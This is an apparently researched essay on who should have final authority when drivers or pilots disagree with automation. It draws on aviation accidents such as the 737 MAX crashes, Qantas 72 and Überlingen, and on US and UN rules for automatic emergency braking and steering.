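In their example, h is 0.3 and m is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If the probability that the person will override is below 0.6, waiting for an override is never the best choice, and the machine may need to alert the person. If the probability is often above 0.6, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that the person may be intervening too much and might need more reason to trust the machine.

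The machine can estimate p by counting how often the person overrode it on earlier occasions. This method suits tasks that a person repeats many times. But a driver may face an emergency only once in several years, and their habits in ordinary traffic may be a poor predictor of what they will do then.

The threshold also depends on the strong assumptions that the person and the machine have the same goal, the costs are known, and the machine's behaviour is close to linear. The simple formula requires the switching costs to grow in the same way in every direction of the machine's state. The estimate treats p as independent of the situation, although people may intervene more readily near danger.

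Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a simulated human whose p they chose in advance. They evaluated navigation and teleoperation tasks in a separate technical report, but left tests with real people to future work. On the drone task, the method's total cost was 40.5, against 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, not the 35% and 47% given in the paper's conclusion. A simpler rule that switched to the human whenever the error was large did worst, at 55.3, because it ignored the cost of switching and the chance that the human wouldn't respond.

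### Should drivers share control or trade it?

Researchers disagree about whether the driver and the automation should steer together at all. De Winter and colleagues published a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. In it, Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for agreement.

Abbink argues that trading control turns the driver into a monitor, with the problems Bainbridge described. Airlines can tolerate this because pilots have training, procedures and usually more time, while drivers have little of any of these. He cites a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, but those who had been supervising the automation did not. He says the purpose of sharing control is to keep drivers ready to catch such failures, and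 any improvement in everyday driving is secondary.

De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a bend is rare, and that shared control still lets the driver's mistakes affect the steering. The everyday benefits are small. In one study, shared control reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, but drivers went faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He adds that drivers find it annoying when the wheel pulls against them. When they agree with the automation, they may feel no force from the wheel and not know whether the automation is on.

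He also uses the one-second experiment to estimate the effect in emergencies. If automatic steering works in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in 1%, the soft motor would lead to

990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 228

collisions in 1,000 emergencies. The stiff motor would lead to 55, and ignoring the driver to 10. On these figures, ignoring the driver remains safest until the automation is wrong in about 27% of cases.

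But in the experiment, the automation steered into traffic when there was no emergency. Such mistakes can happen during ordinary driving, so their number doesn't depend on the number of emergencies. With the same collision rates, the soft motor becomes the safest option once there are more than about 36 dangerous false activations for every 100 real emergencies. As the earlier braking example showed, even an accurate system can have more false activations than real ones, although many of the false ones would not put the car in front of another vehicle. The best design therefore depends on how often the system would steer dangerously without cause, which a simulator experiment can't show.

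Abbink wants to leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) out of the dispute because it acts only when the driver no longer can. De Winter objects that this removes the best example of traded control. Petermeijer explains that AEB works so well because it is relatively easy to tell when a crash is about to happen, and braking hard is the right response. Emergency steering is harder to justify this way because the system must also choose a side and confirm that it is clear.

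The common ground is that the right choice depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the automation can give. Traded control suits structured roads such as motorways, provided the car can request a takeover early or bring itself to safety. Shared control suits moderately complex surroundings, where the automation may reach its limits without notice and the driver has to correct it at once. The paper expected drivers to need full manual control in dense city traffic. That expectation is already out of date in cities with driverless taxis, but the paper also said that better automation would make traded control suitable in more settings.

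The two sides also partly agree. Abbink accepts that traded control is better once a carmaker can take responsibility for the automation while it is active. But Petermeijer says there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that holding the wheel keeps the driver's attention on the road.

The paper presents its account as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that use the same automation in both arrangements. Petermeijer and others had already run such an experiment on a test track, where the automation passed uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers switched the automation off under traded control, and under shared control they corrected it while it pulled against them. They preferred shared control.

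A car could also use gentle shared steering in normal driving and strong automatic steering in an emergency. According to the paper, this needs more research on how to settle conflicts between driver and automation, and on physical safety. A motor strong enough to overpower a startled driver may also hurt the driver's hands.

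## Who should have the last word when the person and the machine disagree?

A driver and a steering motor can often resolve conflicting commands by feel if they have a few seconds. Otherwise, one command has to prevail, and the designer has usually decided in advance which one. Aviation has some of the best evidence on that decision, because flight recorders show second by second what the pilots and the computers commanded.

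### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. To correct this, the company added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors for the wing's angle to the air, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

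The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why pulling back on the control column was not enough. The column moves the elevators, small flaps on the back of the tail. The tail is much larger, and if it tilts too far the wrong way, the elevators can't make up for it. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The tail had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement, so two activations that the pilots didn't correct could take it to its limit.

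The pilots could reverse the tail movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS started pushing the nose down again. Three crews experienced this fault soon after take-off.

| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Cut power to the tail motor after 12 activations | Landed safely |
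| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Trimmed against more than 20 activations, without cutting the power | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Cut the power after two activations, then apparently restored it | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. On the earlier one, a pilot travelling in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain solved the problem by moving two cutout switches that disconnect the tail motor. He turned the motor back on once, and the nose went down again. In his report to the airline, he mentioned neither the switches nor the stall warning, which had shaken the control column throughout the flight, so the next crew started without knowing that the switches had solved the problem.

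KNKT describes three ways pilots could have stopped the tail from moving further out of position. They could have stopped using the trim switches, so that MCAS did not reset. They could have held the switches long enough to undo each movement completely. Or they could have used the cutout switches and moved the tail by hand with the trim wheel. The captain of flight 610 kept control for several minutes by the second method, without knowing what was moving the tail. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. By the end, the column needed 103 pounds (47 kg) of pull, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands.

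In the Ethiopian aircraft, the crew turned off electric trim with the cutout switches while the tail was still pushing the nose down. They had to keep pulling back on the control column, and the preliminary investigation recorded that trimming by hand was not working. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that two brief electric trim movements 32 seconds before impact are consistent with the switches being back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time.

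In principle, then, the pilots had the last word on all three flights, but the accident crews had to work out how to use it while the column shook and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the Federal Aviation Administration's agreement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and trim until there was no force left on the column. The captain of flight 610 pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, but he didn't trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds.

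Another alert could have told the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only with an optional display. Only about a fifth of airlines had bought that display, and Lion Air had not. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor. It treats Boeing as the catalyst, but adds that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

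### Qantas 72: false data in a system with three sensors

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. A few minutes later it dropped again. The two drops injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, throwing some of them against the ceiling. The captain had pulled back on his stick, but at first this seemed to have no effect. He diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

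The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which produced brief false spikes in the measured wing angle. The flight computers compared data from all three units. When one value jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a new spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers accepted it, and the stall protections pushed the nose down.

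The investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. The aircraft compared readings between sensors, which MCAS did not do, and the comparison worked almost every time. Redundancy makes false interventions much rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the person can override one.

### Air France 296: a disputed limit

On 26 June 1988, a new Airbus A320 flew low and slowly over the airfield at Habsheim in eastern France during an air show. The plan was to pass at 100 feet, but the aircraft descended to about 30, with its engines idling and trees ahead. The captain called for full thrust and pulled back on the stick. The engines took several seconds to respond, and the aircraft hit the trees. Three of the 136 people on board died.

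Official investigators blamed the low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late call for thrust. They found that the aircraft and its engines had worked as designed. The captain denied fault, and he and his supporters disputed the flight recorder data. A French court later convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

The two complaints about the automation differ in strength. Harel reports the pilots' claim that the aircraft didn't respond when they asked for more thrust. Jet engines are slow to speed up from idle whether a person or a computer commands them, so a delay alone doesn't show that a computer overrode the captain. Elsewhere, Harel says that the autopilot ignored a command to pull up. He is wrong about the autopilot, because the captain was flying by hand, but envelope protection did limit the captain by stopping the wing from reaching the angle at which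 it would stall.

Without that limit, the pilot might have briefly gained a few feet, but he could also have stalled into the trees. The wing was already producing almost all the lift it could, and only more thrust or an earlier decision could have allowed a sustained climb. The limit therefore probably didn't cause the crash, although the dispute shows how hard it is to prove this to a pilot who felt the aircraft fail to follow his command.

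### Überlingen: two aircraft, two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals between aircraft and coordinates opposite manoeuvres for the pilots to fly.

The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS instructed the crew to climb, while the 757's TCAS instructed its pilots to descend, which they did. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

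The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that would have warned him. He didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction takes priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. Afterwards, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

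### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing differ on who has final authority in aircraft with electronic controls. On an Airbus, the limits in normal operation are hard, so a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can't bank beyond 67 degrees. On a Boeing 777, the limits are soft. Past about 35 degrees, the control wheel resists, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

Hard limits let a pilot react violently without having to be precise. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the wing near its best angle. A pilot with soft limits has to find that angle by feel, which few people can do precisely in an emergency.

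The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled roughly 5 g, twice the design limit, to recover. The aircraft was damaged but landed, and a hard limit at 2.5 g might have made the recovery too slow. Defenders of hard limits can reply that protections against steep banks might have kept the aircraft out of the dive. Accident records can't show which approach is safer, because fatal accidents are too rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in too many other ways.

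Both designs depend on the sensors. If a hard limit acts on a false reading, the pilot can't override it, as the Qantas captain briefly found. Airbus reduces this risk by removing some limits when the computers detect unreliable data, but this can leave the crew without those protections when they are already confused, as happened on Air France 447.

Pilots can override a soft limit only if they are strong enough to push or pull against it. MCAS was neither a hard nor a soft limit, since it moved the tail itself, but it broke the principle behind soft limits, that the pilot can override the automation. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off any automatic nose-down movement of the tail. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active, because otherwise the pilot's pull would have stopped MCAS from working. Boeing's KC-46 tanker has a similar system, but moving the stick disengages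 it.

*A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) describes work on drivers who start to change lanes into a vehicle they haven't noticed. A soft version of the system made the steering wheel harder to turn, while a hard version ignored the driver's steering and briefly steered the car itself. The hard version was better at preventing accidents, but drivers accepted the soft version more readily. Ignoring the driver had the same advantage in the one-second steering experiment, as long as the automation was right.

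Hard limits are easier to justify when they concern the machine's own state. Engineers can measure in advance the angle at which a wing stalls, but whether a gap in the next lane is safe depends on what another driver does.

### Rule one: the person always decides

Many designers hold that the person should always have final authority, a principle known as human-centred automation. The machine may still act first. Muslim and Itoh compare a cruise control that switches itself on, which the driver can cancel at any time, with automatic emergency brakes, which the driver may be unable to release. The brakes can therefore deny the driver final authority.

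The rule would have done little for Lion Air 610. The crew could already switch the motor off, but nobody had explained that option to them, and they didn't know to use it during the six-minute struggle. A stronger version of the rule, requiring that the pilot's ordinary reaction be enough to override the machine, would have helped. If pulling the column had stopped MCAS, both accident crews would have stopped it in the first seconds without having to diagnose the fault.

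In the Qantas aircraft, even an instant override would have come too late for many of those injured, because people without seat belts hit the ceiling almost at once, but it could have made the dives shallower. At Habsheim, the same rule would have allowed the captain to stall the aircraft. The aircraft's measurements appear to have been correct, and he would have been overriding them with a desperate guess.

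At Überlingen, every pilot had final authority over his own aircraft, and the collision happened because the two crews used that authority differently. TCAS works only if at least one crew follows it and the other doesn't manoeuvre against it. If each crew can decide case by case whether to follow it, neither can rely on what the other will do.

Giving the person the last word requires the fewest assumptions about the machine's sensors, which is the main reason to do it. But it assumes that the person has better information than the machine, or at least time to notice when the machine is wrong.

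### Rule two: the machine decides when time runs out

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on automation, argued that no fixed rule is right for every situation. He studied engine failures during take-off, when pilots may have only a second or two to choose between stopping on the runway and continuing into the air. According to Muslim and Itoh, he thinks the machine must act without permission in some time-critical driving situations.

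A simple inequality (not Inagaki's own) shows what this depends on. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, given what the sensors show. Let m and h be the chances that the machine and the person, respectively, would avoid the accident if the emergency were real. Let f be the harm from a false intervention, as a fraction of the harm from the accident. Overriding the person reduces the expected harm if

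p(m − h) > (1 − p)f.

The left side is the benefit of an override when the danger is real, and the right side is the harm it does when the danger is false. Suppose p is 0.9, m is 0.9 and f is 0.05. A person with plenty of time might also have a 0.9 chance of avoiding the accident, so the left side is zero and the person should keep control. With one second to react, h might fall to 0.1. The left side is then 0.72 and the right side 0.005, so the machine should act.

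Suppose that p is 0.01 and that a false intervention is dangerous, so f is 0.3. Even if the person has no chance of avoiding a real accident, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is about 0.3, so the machine should not override the person, no matter how little time is left.

The 737 MAX was closer to this second example. Boeing did not expect airline crews to meet the conditions for MCAS in normal operation, so it was very rarely needed. Boeing's records showed 25 false or early stall warnings around take-off on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly caused by faulty angle sensors. That is only about one per ten million hours, but an MCAS activation during an ordinary climb was still much more likely to come from a bad sensor than from a real stall.

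Harel turns the idea into two "envelopes", or ranges of conditions. In the controller envelope, the person leads and the automation informs and warns. In the protection envelope, the automation overrides the person. In his example, the system warms by 2 °C a minute and would reach 80 °C after 22.5 minutes. The operators get a warning at 60 °C, after 12.5 minutes, and the automation takes over at 70 °C, after 17.5 minutes, with five minutes left to act.

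A fixed temperature has the same weakness as a fixed recovery height would have in Auto GCAS. At 20 °C a minute, the system would go from 70 to 80 °C in 30 seconds, which may be too little time even for the automation to respond. Harel's predicted time to accident handles such rapid heating better.

The prediction still depends on an accurate thermometer. If the thermometer reads 40 °C too high, a system at 35 °C appears to be at 75 °C, and the automation takes control when there is no emergency. For a system with several sensors, such as temperature and pressure, Harel recommends acting on whichever predicts the shortest time. This makes the system less likely to miss a danger, but a single false reading is then enough to take authority from the person. If a designer had applied the same rule to the two angle sensors on the MAX, MCAS would have responded to the bad one on every flight, not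 only on the flights when it was using that side.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree would avoid this, but the protection would be lost when one of them fails. Boeing accepted that loss after the accidents, when it changed MCAS to stay inactive if the two sensors disagree. The loss matters more for a system that the person often needs.

Giving the machine the last word when little time is left would clearly have helped at Überlingen, where TCAS had correct data on both aircraft and its instructions would have separated them. The same rule would not have protected the Qantas passengers, because a false stall looks like an emergency with no time left.

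Harel's reading of Habsheim conflicts with his rule. He concludes that the system should have obeyed the captain because there was no immediate hazard to justify an override. But the aircraft was seconds from the trees, and a measure of time to accident that included them would have given the machine authority. A measure based only on the ground below could have missed them and left authority with the captain. Who gets authority under the rule therefore depends on which dangers the designer chose to measure.

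### Rule three: authority should match ability and responsibility

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between people and automated vehicles, proposed in 2012 that authority should be consistent with ability and responsibility. Neither the person nor the machine should have more authority than it can use well, or be responsible for something it has no authority to change. The balance may shift during an emergency, for example when a driver falls asleep or a sensor fails.

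Flemisch's rule describes the fault in MCAS more precisely than the other rules do. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The system still used one sensor, so its ability to recognise a false angle did not grow with its authority. The pilots were responsible for correcting its mistakes without knowing that it existed. The rule would have required Boeing either to improve the system's information or to keep its authority small, and in both cases to explain the system to the crews.

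The controller at Überlingen was in the opposite position, with his responsibility and authority intact but his ability reduced. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. TCAS had newer and better information about the two aircraft's heights, so under Flemisch's rule its instruction should have taken priority over his.

The rule is harder to apply during a flight than afterwards, because someone has to measure ability while it is changing. On Lion Air 610, the captain was coping with the trim, but the first officer did not when he took over. Both were qualified to fly the aircraft, so a licence, the only measure of ability available in advance, didn't distinguish them.

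The machine's ability can also look better than it is. Before the Qantas flight, the A330 had three data units and an excellent record, and anyone judging it by that record would have given it the authority it had. The rule depends on designers knowing when the sensors are likely to be wrong, so it can't correct for a weakness that nobody has discovered.

The court held the captain responsible for the crash at Habsheim, although the aircraft had limited his final command. If his earlier choices of height, speed and thrust caused the crash, the ruling is consistent with Flemisch's rule that responsibility should match authority, because he had full authority over those choices. If the automation overrides a pilot in cruise because of a false sensor reading, the pilot has a much stronger claim not to be responsible for what follows.

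### Switching the machine off

Whichever rule a designer adopts, a person must be able to turn off a faulty machine. Harel wants the return to manual control to be fast but hard to trigger by accident, for instance by requiring both hands.

Accidental disconnection is dangerous. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a failed indicator light when someone apparently nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. Harel gives the example of the supertanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran onto a reef in 1967 after the crew unintentionally selected an unfamiliar steering mode in which the wheel no longer moved the rudder.

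People also override automation that is working correctly, either on purpose or by accident. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed. In a car, a driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake may cancel the automatic braking that would have saved them.

Requiring both hands would prevent many slips, but it suits some emergencies badly. A pilot who is pulling with 47 kg of force has no hand to spare. In an airliner, the second pilot can reach the switch, but a car has only one driver. Requiring two separate actions with one hand, or a button held down for a second, would prevent many accidental presses without this problem. Neither would stop someone who has misunderstood the situation and acts deliberately.

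The switch should also disable only the automation. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX disconnected both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim, so a crew that stopped MCAS also lost the quickest way to undo its trim changes. The Ethiopian crew had to choose between leaving the tail stuck in the wrong position and restoring power to a motor that MCAS could use again. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let them keep using the trim switches on the column.

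A designer can also let the person cancel a single intervention without switching off the whole system. In a car, pressing the accelerator cancels the automatic braking under way, and the system remains ready for the next emergency. MCAS also allowed pilots to reverse one intervention, but it began another five seconds later on the same false reading. After the accidents, Boeing limited it to one activation for each steep-angle event. A repeated intervention can be right, as when Auto GCAS has to save an unconscious pilot twice. But once a person has deliberately undone the same command three or four times, a faulty sensor is a more likely explanation than a mistake by the person.

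## How are cars with emergency automation approved?

In many countries, regulations limit carmakers' freedom to decide whether the driver or the car has final control. They determine whether a driver can switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) and how hard a driver may have to push to overpower a steering motor. The United States sets pass-or-fail tests for AEB. The United Nations vehicle regulations began with similar tests, but the newest one relies mainly on the carmaker's own argument that its system is safe.

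### The American braking tests

In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new passenger vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the system must warn the driver and then brake when a collision is imminent. It must work at any speed from 10 to 145 km/h behind another vehicle, and from 10 to 73 km/h when a pedestrian is ahead. The track tests use lower speeds, and people often confuse these with the operating speeds, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which supplies test equipment. The table shows the test speeds with a vehicle ahead.

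| Vehicle ahead | Car's speed, driver doesn't brake | Car's speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| 12–40 m ahead at the same speed, then braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The test driver holds a steady speed and lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning. In the runs where the driver also brakes, they press the pedal one second after the warning, and the system has to add whatever braking is missing. The car passes only if it doesn't touch the target.

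The hardest of these tests is probably the one at 80 km/h with a gap of only 12 metres, which is about half a second of driving. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) and the test car can brake at 8 m/s². If the test car starts braking t seconds after the vehicle ahead, the gap has already shrunk by 2.45t² metres and the two are closing at 4.9t metres a second. The test car then sheds that closing speed at 3.1 m/s². To avoid contact,

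2.45t² + (4.9t)² / (2 × 3.1) ≤ 12, so t ≤ 1.4 seconds.

A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hit the vehicle ahead.

In the pedestrian tests, adult or child mannequins cross from either side, stand in the road or walk along it. NHTSA runs these tests in daylight and in darkness, with separate low-beam and high-beam tests in the dark. In one test, a parked vehicle hides the pedestrian. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected a mistake that carmakers found in that test. The permitted positioning errors could add up so that the mannequin stepped out 0.75 metres from the car's side instead of 1 metre. For a narrow car, this cut the time available to recognise the pedestrian and start braking from about 0.35 seconds to 0.15.

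All the tests take place on a dry, straight and nearly level track, with no rain or fog and no bridges or signs overhead. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. The standard therefore tests rear-end braking in the conditions where PARTS found it works best.

### One collision is a failure

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. Petitioners also wanted several attempts at each test, so that a car could pass by avoiding the target in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests.

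A five-out-of-seven rule would be lenient, since a car that hit the target in one run out of ten would still pass about 97% of the time. The existing rule is very strict because NHTSA can run any number of tests at any speed in the permitted ranges. A car that avoided the target 99 times out of 100 would have about a 40% chance of hitting it at least once in 50 runs. A maker that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a car that hits the target in far fewer than one run in 100.

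NHTSA argued that the rule was achievable by 2029. In its tests of 2023 models, one vehicle avoided contact at every speed in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. That vehicle cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it to meet the new standard. The agency also cited Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

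The law allows NHTSA to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology, so the agency did not have to show that any car on sale already met every requirement. But one car that nearly met them is weak evidence that all carmakers could meet them in every model, including heavy ones.

### False braking and the off switch

The standard includes only two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver, so a car can brake gently by mistake and still pass.

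Neither test covers the driver who has seen the obstacle and is about to steer round it. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. By the earlier simple calculation, a driver could still swerve until 0.76 seconds before. A car that braked that late would hit the target, so the no-contact rule makes designers accept some braking that attentive drivers find unnecessary. NHTSA removed "imminent" from the test requirement to make clear that the test doesn't cover when the brakes come on. A car that brakes far too early can therefore pass, provided it ignores the steel plate and the two vehicles.

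The requirements do not specify whether pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel should cancel the braking, so the carmaker decides. The test procedure does not show what the carmaker chose, because the test driver always lifts off the accelerator.

The rules ban a button that turns automatic emergency braking (AEB) off, except in police vehicles and for modes such as towing or low-range four-wheel drive. AEB normally has to come back on whenever the driver restarts the car. If the system detects a fault in itself, it may reduce its performance or shut down, but it must light a warning lamp. The carmaker decides what counts as a fault.

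Carmakers wanted drivers to be able to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) on racetracks, in parades, off-road, and when something like a kayak overhanging the windscreen might confuse the sensors. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect such equipment and deactivate itself. Volkswagen supplied data on more than 30,000 European cars, which do have an off switch. Only 0.2% of the cars had AEB switched off more than ten times, and drivers switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of more than 12 million trips, or at most about 600.

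NHTSA dismissed these figures because roads and drivers differ between Europe and the United States. It offered no evidence that American drivers would use the switch more. But if drivers almost never use it, banning it also does them little harm, except in the rare cases where the system keeps braking wrongly. A ban also removes some of the pressure on designers to avoid false activations. The designers of Auto GCAS felt that pressure because pilots could switch the system off.

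### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until 2032. The 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, although its title presents the extension as final.

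CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests from its consumer rating programme, in which the AEB systems of 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. In 2024 the agency told carmakers that rapid progress made the deadline achievable, so the proposal is a clear change of position. The test results are consistent with that progress, since most models could have improved enough to stop for a stationary car at 70 km/h and still fail at 80 km/h or at night. NHTSA's leadership had also changed with the new administration, so the test results may not be the only reason for the proposal.

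The agency's main worry, as quoted by Land Line, is that makers could not self-certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. Under self-certification, a model that can't meet a standard can't be sold, however good it is otherwise.

The Alliance sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, and the court paused the case the following month at the government's request, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance considers stopping from 100 km/h without contact unrealistic, and its president predicts unpredictable and erratic braking unless NHTSA changes the standard substantially, according to a Reuters report carried in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The trade body has an interest in a weaker rule, but its prediction is plausible because the tests reward early braking much more than they penalise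 false braking. MITRE found no sign that today's AEB causes cars to be hit from behind, but makers did not tune those systems to pass this standard.

Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. These benefits would build up gradually as new cars replace old ones. If the estimates are right and every car built in the two extra years would otherwise have met the standard, the delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The real number is probably lower, because many makers will improve their systems anyway and some models might have been withdrawn from sale. The proposal also asks for comments on technical changes to the standard, which could matter more than the delay.

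### United Nations rules for braking and steering

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. It requires less braking than the American standard. In its test with a stationary car, the vehicle must avoid a collision at speeds up to roughly 40 km/h, and at 60 km/h it may still hit the target at up to 35 km/h. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat one failed run, but the total number of failures is limited. A car that avoided the target nine times out of ten would pass a scenario requiring avoidance about 97% of the time, the same as under the rule American carmakers wanted. Later amendments added tests with cyclists.

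Regulation 152 gives the driver more authority. The car must let the driver interrupt the warning and the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. The maker may also fit an off switch, as long as switching off takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on at the next start.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering. It allows a car to steer by itself briefly to avoid a collision, normally without leaving its lane, and it limits the force a driver needs to overrule the system to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, this is a torque of

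50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton-metres.

This limit would allow the soft motor in the one-second steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, but not the stiff one. Marcano's system for protecting motorcyclists, which can apply up to 12 newton-metres, would also exceed the limit on a wheel of that size.

The rule also excludes steering that ignores the driver's input entirely, the arrangement that avoided every obstacle in that experiment when the automation was right. Under Regulation 79, some startled drivers will therefore push the car back into an obstacle, but most drivers can stop a system that steers the wrong way. A fixed force of 50 newtons is harder to apply for a frail driver or one with a single hand on the wheel.

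### Regulation 157: ten seconds and then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. When the system approaches a foreseeable limit, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The warnings must become stronger within four seconds. The car keeps driving and may not start its minimal-risk manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, it slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its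 hazard lights.

A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so a car that doesn't slow down earlier must be able to drive itself for more than 500 metres after asking the driver to take over. Ten seconds is in the middle of the range that researchers recommend. For the few drivers who need longer, cars approved under Regulation 157 stop themselves, a safeguard that Level 3 alone does not guarantee.

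If a collision becomes imminent while the system is driving, it has to brake or swerve by itself, without waiting for the driver. The regulation even specifies which collisions the car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in front. It must do so if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres a second. This gives the car 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 10 metres a second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it cuts in closer than that, the regulation accepts that a collision may be unavoidable.

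The introduction to Regulation 157, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions limit this. Turning the steering wheel overrides the system only above a threshold that prevents accidental takeovers. The system may also reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, so the car may not respond if a driver wakes up and steers towards a lorry. Regulation 157 thus lets the system keep control of the steering in emergencies where a drowsy driver is most likely to make a mistake, whereas Regulation 79 gives the driver final control.

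### Regulation 171: the driver stays responsible

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. According to the text in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, these systems support but do not replace the driver, and only automated driving systems may let the driver stop paying attention.

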